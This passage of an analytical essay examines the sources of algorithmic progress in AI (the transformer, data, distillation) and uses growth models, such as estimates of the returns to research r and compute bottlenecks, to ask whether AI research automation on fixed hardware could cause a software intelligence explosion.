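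Because the gains multiply, the study calculates each one's share from logarithms. It attributes 72% of the total to the transformer, and 88% to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together. Many small refinements came between the two. An earlier version of the study, extended to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, gave a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, and people still quote that number.

All these totals depend on a long extrapolation. As Epoch AI points out, the experiments stopped at about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and those with LSTMs at less than a tenth of that. The extrapolation extends some five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM data, so a small change in slope changes the result greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues held the measured error at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP fixed and varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in each direction, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.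 The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total in every variant they tried.

The LSTM's slope is also less certain than the transformer's. The transformer's exponent of 0.093 agrees with an independent study that found 0.092 to 0.106, and researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while hardly anyone has tried to scale LSTMs. Better settings might improve large LSTMs and shrink the gap. Similarly, researchers long considered SGD much worse than AdamW for transformers, until others found settings that nearly eliminated the difference.

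Some evidence points the other way. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, 2026) argues that the study understates how much depends on scale by treating mixtures of experts as a fixed twofold gain. It cites one paper that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and another that estimates a twentyfold gain at 10<sup>20</sup>. The estimates differ widely, but in both papers the gain rises with compute.

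### The case for better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that forecasters use "algorithmic progress" to mean any progress that compute does not explain, and that most of it comes from better data. He compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on web pages that had gone through little quality control. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, to make it as good as possible at benchmarks. Llama 2 can probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

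AI companies spend heavily on data, which suggests that they think it matters. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, a supplier of training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue as of August 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including simulated environments where models practise tasks. But these figures don't measure how much compute the data saved.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure that. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models with combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. The 2019 text was a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 text came from a far larger crawl of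 the internet, and its creators trained a program to pick out the passages most likely to improve a model.

Better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 over the six years, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. These factors do not multiply to the joint gain either. Changing the text and the recipe together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, while multiplying the two factors would give 44-fold.

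Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer first, but the two studies measured different things. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so a comparison that starts from GPT-2 misses the largest gain in architecture. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text and scored them on predicting more of it, so their experiments could not detect gains from better text. Byrnes adds that better training data does little for a model's ability to predict a fixed collection of text but can greatly improve its benchmark scores. Scale-dependence is therefore a good candidate for explaining the older rates, which Ho and colleagues based on text prediction. Data is a better candidate for explaining the faster rates that researchers have since found with benchmarks.

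The factor of 12 may not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity and learns less if much of its text is junk, whereas a large one can learn from nearly any text that is even slightly useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget has to train on it many times. Patel and Han accept both points, and Forethought cites a paper which claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. The gains from filtering would then shrink as compute grows, unlike those from the transformer, which increase.

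It is sometimes impossible to tell from a finished model whether a gain came from data or algorithms. In a discussion of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a commenter cited Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, as an example of a large gain without distillation or synthetic data. Gopher needed about a tenth as much compute as two families of open models from 2023 to reach the same score on a test of common sense. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about twenty times as much text from books. Better engineering at DeepMind could explain the difference just as well, and the published information is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

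### Synthetic data and distillation

Models can also produce training text for other models. An early example of distillation is DistilBERT, a small copy of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold if only DistilBERT's own training is counted, but training both models takes 103% of the original compute.

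Several gains of this size could explain a good part of the fast rates since 2023. Epoch AI is not convinced by this explanation, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason for another trend, the roughly threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to run a model of given quality. A commenter objected that distillation should produce only one large drop, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes replied that one developer might distil an older leading model into a student with 100 billion parameters, while another distils a newer, better model into a student with 40 billion. The two students may do equally well on benchmarks, so the compute needed for that performance keeps falling as long as the teachers keep improving. A company with fixed hardware would need better software to get better teachers,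 since it could no longer train larger ones.

### What made GPT-2 cheap

The cost of matching GPT-2 is a useful test case because the target has stayed the same. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips over a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Karpathy's *nanochat*, a compact program for training a small chatbot, can now produce a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training takes three hours on eight H100s and costs $73. The cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years.

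Byrnes suggested how the 600 might break down. The figures are his guesses, which he offered as a plausibility check and did not measure.

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |
| All together | 600 |

Excluding cheaper hardware, a 100-fold gain remains, or 1.9-fold a year, and data accounts for the largest part of it. *nanochat* was trained on carefully selected educational pages, which Byrnes strongly expects to help a great deal on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

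Cunningham and colleagues give a figure that looks similar, a 700-fold cut between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's prediction error. But they credit all of it to algorithms, so the comparable number in Byrnes's breakdown is at most 100. Gundlach's analysis of the public training contest is closer to the higher figure. He estimates a 300-fold reduction in operations, including the effect of better data, and a gain of a little over twofold from utilisation, which multiply to more than 600. The choice of target may explain some of the disagreement, since different improvements help with text prediction and with benchmarks, but a sevenfold difference over the same seven years mostly shows how rough these estimates are.

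Whichever is right, the compute used per GPT-2-sized training run fell, so gains that appear only at large scale cannot explain these savings. The savings are the best evidence that software can improve a lot at a fixed level of performance. They are weaker evidence about the frontier, because the people who achieved them could draw on seven years of other people's research, much of it done on far larger clusters.

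### If the hardware stopped growing

By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, a laboratory that froze its training compute at the 2017 level would have gained about 77-fold in efficiency by moving from LSTMs to modern transformers, and perhaps another twofold from mixtures of experts. The total is roughly 150-fold, nearly all of it from the transformer, compared with 3,360-fold for a laboratory that kept up with the growth in compute. Forethought made a similar comparison with an earlier version of the data and found that holding compute at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP lengthened the doubling time of efficiency from about 7 months to about 13. The doubling time would have been far longer without the transformer.

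Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case of this dependence. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms, *T* the training compute, and let capabilities be

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 25 to 100 increases capabilities from 2,500 to 10,000. Raising *A* to 400 adds nothing, because the laboratory has too little compute to benefit from the better algorithms. Under this equation, even a brilliant automated research team would soon stop improving capabilities if its chips were fixed. Scale-dependent gains point towards this pattern, though nobody claims that reality is this strict.

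A laboratory would still keep its existing scale under a freeze. If someone found another design with a steeper slope, its advantage could be enormous immediately at the size of current training runs. Forethought therefore thinks scale-dependence can support either side. It lowers the estimate of what past research achieved at constant compute. But if each level of compute makes new algorithms available, past research at small scale is a poor guide to how many remain to be found at large scale, and an AI workforce on very large clusters might find more than the historical record suggests. This second argument depends on algorithms nobody has seen, so it widens the range of possible outcomes without showing that a fast one is likely.

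Cunningham and colleagues mention another possible reply, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that help most at large scale because growing compute made those the ones worth finding. With hardware frozen, they would look for improvements that work at the scale they have. Epoch AI doubts that there are many large improvements of this kind, since people would probably have found them already. A lack of incentive would explain only in part why they had not been found, because university groups and companies with few chips have always had good reason to look for efficiency gains that do not need scale, and have mostly found modest ones.

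The evidence from 2025 is more encouraging for software gains on fixed hardware. Epoch AI observes that AI became considerably more capable that year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. But companies were still adding chips, which they could use to run experiments, generate data and let models reason longer. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which may itself depend on scale. A model has to solve some of the problems before it can be rewarded, and Forethought notes that small models trained this way level off at far lower performance than larger models trained for longer. Nobody has measured how the compute saved by this training changes with scale.

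If progress comes mainly from data, AI might be able to supply that data. Patel and Han cite a comment by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training text look like work an automated researcher could do by changing the text, training a model and checking whether it does better. The supply of web pages limits how far this can go. Cunningham and colleagues describe filtering as a one-time boost but expect post-training data to be easier to expand and automate, since AI could help design the environments in which models practise.

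A model can also produce data that is better than its usual output. If it reasons about a problem for an hour and reaches an answer that a program can check, developers can train it to reach such answers in a few minutes. Repeating this could improve a model without a larger teacher, though the hour of reasoning uses chips that the laboratory could have used for something else. As with Qwen3, such data mostly improves the skills it targets. To speed up AI research, a laboratory would need problems that it could use to train research skills, and many of those require a long experiment to check.

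## When software improvement sustains itself

When AI systems do the research on fixed hardware, progress speeds up if better software enlarges the AI workforce faster than new improvements get harder to find, and slows down if it doesn't. Economists compare these two rates with a simple growth model, and most forecasts of a software intelligence explosion use some version of it.

### The loop in a small example

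*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes an imaginary laboratory with fixed hardware. It starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows. Eth and Davidson call this a fizzle.

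Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before. Two researchers write the three papers for the second doubling in a month and a half, and four researchers finish the third in just over a month. Each doubling takes 75% as long as the last, so an endless series of them would take only eight months in total, and efficiency would become infinite at that point. No real laboratory could reach infinite efficiency. The example gives that result because it includes nothing that stops the acceleration.

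Research gets harder in both cases. Progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, because each doubling also doubles the workforce.

### The growth model

The general version comes from the economist Charles Jones, who used it in the 1990s to explain growth in whole economies:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here *A* is the level of the software, measured so that doubling it lets the same chips do twice as much research. *R* is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

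The exponent λ describes how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once. It is usually below 1, because parallel researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and a thousand times as many researchers make it 63 times as fast.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is clearer after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate of the software:

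$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

If effort stays the same, each doubling of *A* divides its growth rate by 2<sup>β</sup>. With β at 0.6, a fixed team's rate of relative progress would fall by about a third with each doubling.

Suppose AI now does all the research on fixed hardware. Effort is then proportional to *A*, say *R* = *cA*, and the growth rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

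If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The threshold therefore depends only on the ratio

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

which is the returns to software research. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate when *r* is exactly 1, and slows down when *r* is below 1. The ratio is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, provided effort has been growing steadily. In the small example, *r* is about 0.63 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the accelerating case.

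In this model, each doubling takes 2<sup>λ(1/*r* − 1)</sup> times as long as the one before. The table shows the result if the first doubling takes six months and λ is 0.6. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% longer | 15 months | 100 months |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 60 months |
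| 1.2 | 7% shorter | 3.2 months | 45 months |
| 2 | 19% shorter | 0.9 months | 28 months |

Progress changes gradually as *r* crosses 1. A laboratory with an *r* of 1.2 would at first look much like one with an *r* of 0.8, and it might take a couple of years to tell them apart.

Changing λ while keeping *r* the same changes how sharply progress speeds up or slows down, but does not move the threshold. Eth and Davidson's calculations leave out duplicated work, which amounts to setting λ to 1. With an *r* of 0.7, each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last. With an *r* of 3, each takes 63% as long as the last, so a first doubling of 30 days is followed by doublings of 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

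The threshold also does not determine how fast progress is at the start, so a fizzle that starts fast can be more disruptive in its first year than an explosion that starts slowly. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency currently doubles about every six months, and they guess that the much larger workforce of AI researchers might cut this to a month or two. If it fell to one month and *r* were 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year. In the table's last row, where *r* is 2 but the first doubling takes six months, software would improve almost fivefold in the first year.

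The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a laboratory has to train a new model before many of its discoveries can improve its AI researchers. If a training run takes three months, efficiency can't keep doubling every month through new models alone. Eth and Davidson reply that a laboratory could use part of each gain to shorten its training runs. A thirtyfold gain in training efficiency might cut a run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for making the model more capable. They expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent one, though they call the question open.

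### Estimating r from human research

Nobody has yet watched AI do all the research, but *r* also applies to human researchers, and there are decades of data on them. Over a period when efficiency grew at a steady rate *g<sub>A</sub>* and effort at a steady rate *g<sub>R</sub>*, the gains from extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of the research. This means that λ*g<sub>R</sub>* = β*g<sub>A</sub>*, and so

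$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

Calculating *r* doesn't require separate values for λ and β, which are hard to measure. It can be calculated by dividing *g<sub>A</sub>* by *g<sub>R</sub>*, with both growth rates expressed as natural logarithms. If training efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, *g<sub>A</sub>* is 0.99. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have recently grown about 2.4-fold a year, which makes *g<sub>R</sub>* 0.86 and *r* 1.15.

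Several people have made more careful estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects some of them, including one for chess programs by Ege Erdil and colleagues and two from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Eth and Davidson report others, mostly from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Reported by |
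|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 | | Eth and Davidson |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | | Eth and Davidson |
| Logic puzzles (satisfiability) | 3.5 | | Eth and Davidson |

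Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The figures for vision and language describe the compute needed to train a model. The feedback loop depends on how much research a laboratory can get from running a model, so these figures are only an indirect guide.

Eth and Davidson think that efficiency data miss some of the progress. Gains from post-training and from running models faster multiply with gains in training, which might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. Software also gives AI systems abilities that no earlier system had at any price, and they suggest this could raise *r* by up to another factor of two. Their best guess is that *r* is between 1 and 4 for recent AI research.

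Eth and Davidson then lower the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. Past researchers had more chips for experiments every year, and each increase in scale gave them new easy discoveries. Researchers would have neither advantage if hardware were frozen. Tadepalli's list of published estimates includes only their higher range of 1 to 4, which does not apply to an explosion on existing chips. The adjustments are all judgements, and they are large enough to make the difference between a fizzle and a rapid explosion, so Eth and Davidson's conclusion that an explosion is "at least decently likely" depends heavily on them.

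### Why the estimates fall on both sides of 1

Because *r* is a ratio of two uncertain numbers, a different measure of either can reverse the conclusion. The next table combines three rates of efficiency growth with three measures of effort that Tadepalli discusses.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Research and engineering staff across the sector (1.23-fold a year) | Staff at leading companies (2.4-fold) | Staff and experimental compute combined (3.2-fold) |
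|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (small models, fixed data) | 2.3 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 2.7-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 4.8 | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| 10-fold (Anson Ho's best guess) | 11 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

None of the three measures of effort is clearly right. Leading companies use ideas from universities and rivals, so growth in their own staff probably overstates growth in the effort behind their software. Counting staff across the whole sector includes many people who never work on making models more efficient. Adding experimental compute accounts for the chips researchers need to test ideas, but in a loop with fixed hardware only the labour part of that effort could grow.

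The vision estimate of *r* depends heavily on the efficiency rate. An *r* of 1.4 corresponds to the compute needed to train an image classifier halving every nine months. Hernandez and Brown, who retrained the models themselves, found a halving time of 16 months. With the same growth in effort, their figure would reduce *r* to about 0.8.

An Epoch AI author makes a similar argument, but for a higher *r*. Estimates for language models have generally assumed that efficiency grows about threefold a year, while his best guess is now tenfold. He expects this correction to raise *r* several-fold, but the change would only about double *r*, which depends on the logarithm of the rate. He also thinks progress may have sped up recently, in which case today's rate shouldn't be compared with older data on effort.

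The same essay argues that all these estimates may also be far too high because they credit researchers with scale-dependent gains that came partly from training larger models. If only the gains that do not depend on scale count, Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 2.6-fold over eleven years implies an *r* of about 0.1. That is too low, because researchers did invent the transformer, which would have been better than its predecessors even at a fixed scale. Still, the role of scale means that the central estimates in the literature are more likely to be too high than too low for a laboratory that cannot add chips.

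Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. The table supports their conclusion, since more years of the same statistics would not settle which measure of effort is right.

### Efficiency and capability

The standard model combines all research effort into one number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, finds this implausible. He notes that it would mean some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

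Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can do, while people have to do the rest. AI can improve in both capability, which is the share of tasks it can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Getting better at a task AI can already do counts as efficiency in this model, although most people would call it capability.

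Research needs every kind of task, and extra work on one kind only partly makes up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how far it can. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an economic model of automation, because nobody has measured it for AI research. If *L* is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks that AI can do, then even with unlimited AI labour total research cannot exceed

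$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

His formulas give the following amounts of research, compared with what the human researchers would achieve alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to 10 times the human staff | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 134,000 |

In the first row, making AI ten times as efficient hardly helps, because people still do half of the tasks and cannot keep up. In the first column, automating 99% of tasks instead of 90% adds almost nothing, because the chips are already fully occupied and the laboratory can only spread the same AI labour over more tasks. To make large gains, a laboratory has to both automate more tasks and make its AI more efficient.

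This gives two conditions for an explosion in place of one. Let efficiency grow in proportion to *A*<sup>η</sup>, and let the share of tasks that only people can do shrink in proportion to *A*<sup>−μ</sup>. The two returns are

$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} \qquad\qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}$$

and both must be above 1. In the long run the smaller one determines whether progress accelerates, so rapid gains in capability cannot make up for slow gains in efficiency, or the reverse. Efficiency returns are essentially the *r* of the standard model, but applied to running AI systems.

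In this model, people always keep some of the tasks. If AI could do all of them, the capability condition would disappear and *r<sub>E</sub>* would decide the outcome. Eth and Davidson begin their analysis at full automation.

### Putting numbers on both conditions

For efficiency, Tadepalli needs the rate at which it gets cheaper to run a model of fixed ability. He gives half the weight to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate from the prices of open models, 3.2-fold a year on a test of graduate-level science. Three estimates of training efficiency share the other half. The weighted average is 0.92 in logarithms, or about 2.5-fold a year, and dividing it by staff growth gives

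$$r_E = \frac{0.92}{0.86} = 1.07$$

The weights matter because the price data alone would give 1.36 and the three training estimates alone 0.78. The price data measure the right thing, but they cover few models and less than two years. One of the training estimates, the 2.6-fold gain that does not depend on scale, pulls the average down a good deal.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli starts from the "time horizon" that METR, a non-profit organisation, measures for AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software, so with fixed hardware they would double about every nine months.

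To convert a longer horizon into a larger share of tasks, he assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none that is longer. He also needs to know how much of researchers' time goes into long tasks. Based on how long people took to complete METR's test tasks, he estimates that the share of working time in tasks longer than *T* hours falls in proportion to *T*<sup>−1.31</sup>. Each doubling of the horizon then lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. With 1.93 as the yearly growth of the horizon in logarithms,

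$$r_C = \frac{1.31 \times 0.46 \times 1.93}{(1-0.61)\times 0.86} \approx 3.5$$

or 3.45 with unrounded inputs. Capability therefore seems to improve much faster than an explosion requires.

This estimate is less certain than its distance from 1 suggests. The exponent of 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours, and including tasks between one and four hours reduces it to 0.52. That change alone would lower *r<sub>C</sub>* to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero, which means that work on one task cannot make up for a shortage of another, would also lower it to about 1.4. Both changes together would lower *r<sub>C</sub>* to about 0.5.

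METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring. A model might be able to finish week-long programming tasks and still be poor at deciding which idea a laboratory should spend six months on. The time horizon would then keep growing, but the share of work that needs people would stop shrinking.

### An explosion in 49% of draws

Tadepalli gave each of his six inputs a range and drew 200,000 random combinations. The 95% interval was 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. The median for capability returns was 2.01, well below his main estimate of 3.45, because his ranges for σ and the task-length exponent extend further below his main values than above them.

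The efficiency condition held in 56% of the draws, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. In 37% only capability improved fast enough, in 7% only efficiency did, and in 7% neither did.

The 49% is the share of combinations that pass the test when he draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. He stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion, and different ranges would give a different share. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

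At Tadepalli's main estimate, a policy that reduced efficiency returns by 6% would rule out an explosion, while the same reduction in capability returns would change nothing. But the estimate's interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so a regulator could hardly target a reduction that precisely.

An explosion in Tadepalli's sense can also be very slow, because his definition concerns what happens as software improves without limit. If the first doubling took six months and λ were 0.6, an *r* of 1.07 would give ten doublings in 53 months, against 61 months for an *r* of 0.99. With an *r* of 1.07, the model would take almost 19 years to reach infinite growth. Draws just above and just below the threshold for an explosion therefore give nearly the same progress for the first several years.

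The model leaves out experimental compute, and including it could lower the estimates. It also treats better judgement about what to research as an efficiency gain on one task, so it cannot represent an AI that speeds up the whole field by choosing far better projects than any person would. Tadepalli acknowledges both omissions and also acknowledges that his growth rates come from different periods.

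### The objection from diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that improvement can sustain itself for long. He argues against the claim that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch.

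Thorstad gives examples from several fields. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because the semiconductor industry greatly increased its research, while the productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad grants that AI may handle large bodies of knowledge better than people do, which would remove one cause of the decline. But he argues that good ideas run out because of the nature of the problem being studied, whoever works on it, so replacing people with AI would not restore the supply.

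This is a strong reply to some older arguments. Nick Bostrom illustrated an intelligence explosion by assuming that the difficulty of improving AI falls in proportion to its intelligence. In the growth model, this means β is zero, so ideas never get harder to find and a fixed team could sustain exponential progress forever. Bostrom justified this by assuming that Moore's law had needed roughly constant effort, which the eighteen-fold decline contradicts.

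The argument is weaker against Eth and Davidson, whose model includes diminishing returns from the start. Thorstad himself notes that some defenders of an explosion include them. Whether diminishing returns prevent an explosion depends on their size, and Moore's law is a poor example for his case. Doubling every two years for 43 years gives about 21 doublings, while an eighteen-fold increase in research effort is a little over four. So *r* for chips was about 5, even though each doubling was much harder than the last. Research productivity can therefore fall steeply while *r* stays well above 1. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates, about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for the chips used in AI, but caution that these may be somewhat high.

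Thorstad also argues from bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process can go faster but the rest cannot, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. Tadepalli's ceiling gives the same factor of ten when AI can do 90% of tasks and σ is zero. But in his model the share of tasks that needs people keeps shrinking, so the ceiling keeps rising. An explosion fails if the ceiling rises too slowly, but a bottleneck at any given moment does not show how fast the ceiling will rise.

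Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. Part of this is because chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one at any level, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The growth model also avoids the problem because *A* measures how much research a chip can do, not how intelligent the AI is, but this makes the model's conclusion weaker. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would give a laboratory a thousand times as much research labour, which is not the same as an AI a thousand times as intelligent as a person, and might not lead to one.

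Thorstad argues that rapid growth at one time is poor evidence of rapid growth later. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that a slightly better designer produces a much better machine, citing Alan Turing's success in designing a computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also points to a 1960 model that fitted past population growth well but projected an infinite population by 2026.

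Estimates of *r* use far more data than Chalmers did, but they too are based on past research that people did while the available hardware was growing. Eth and Davidson accept that *r* must eventually fall to zero as software approaches its physical limits. But they see no good reason to expect the first AI systems that can do all of AI research to be close to those limits, because training those systems will probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses while growing up.

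## Whether fixed hardware would hold research back

AI researchers seldom know whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it, and training takes chips. With a fixed number of chips, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. This would be a compute bottleneck, a limit that scarce compute puts on research speed and that more or better researchers cannot remove. In the simplest growth model, which has no such limit, a laboratory can always make more progress by adding researchers.

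Diminishing returns make fixed hardware more of a constraint. Once researchers are using every chip as well as possible, they can't run more experiments each month. If each new discovery then takes more experiments than the last, progress slows down however clever the researchers are. Tom Davidson considers this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, but explains in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) why he doesn't find it convincing.

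### How laboratories divide their research compute

AI companies behave as if experiments matter. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
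|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used for each released model and converted the estimates to dollars, using assumed ranges for utilisation and chip rental prices. The results are rough. One video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training total, and excluding that model's family would lower the company's share to 12.2%.

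Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so their share of the calculations is smaller than their share of the spending. Still, even these two companies, which could copy the leaders and so should have needed fewer experiments, spent most of their compute on something other than final runs. Epoch AI concludes that ideas spreading from the leaders do not remove the cost of experimenting.

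If final runs take a tenth of the computing budget, the rest could cover nine more sets of runs at full size, 900 at a hundredth of the size, or 9,000 at a thousandth. How much fixed hardware would hold research back depends heavily on how large a laboratory's experiments need to be.

Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its research budget as well as possible, an input's share of the budget equals its effect at the margin. If experiments take half the budget, 1% more experimental compute adds about 0.5% to research effort. This holds only for small changes, so spending shares do not settle whether fixed hardware would hold research back. Automation could multiply research labour a hundredfold or more while compute stays the same, and the effect of that depends on how well labour can replace compute.

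### The elasticity of substitution

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Tadepalli used an elasticity between different research tasks, whereas this one is between labour and compute. The standard formula is

$$R = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where *R* is research effort, *K* is experimental compute, *L* is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*<sup>γ</sup>*L*<sup>1−γ</sup>. When σ is 0, *R* is simply the smaller of the two inputs, so extra labour without extra compute achieves nothing.

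Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each, at equal weights, and then adds labour while its compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | With 100,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | about 25,000 | no limit |

When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the inputs are complements. A shortage of one limits what the other can do, so research effort has a ceiling. Above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. The table shows research effort rather than the speed of progress. With the λ of 0.6 used earlier, ten times the effort makes progress about four times as fast.

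The elasticity σ also changes the condition for an explosion. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), the usual condition that *r* must exceed 1 applies only if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* times the weight on labour must exceed 1, so with equal weights *r* must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as the software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that requirement fairly implausible, since human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

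### What the companies' choices show

Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, and Cheryl Wu, an economist at Yale, tried to estimate σ from the way AI companies reacted to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are easy to exchange, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. The relationship is

$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{L}\right) = \sigma\,\ln\left(\frac{w}{p}\right) + \text{constant}$$

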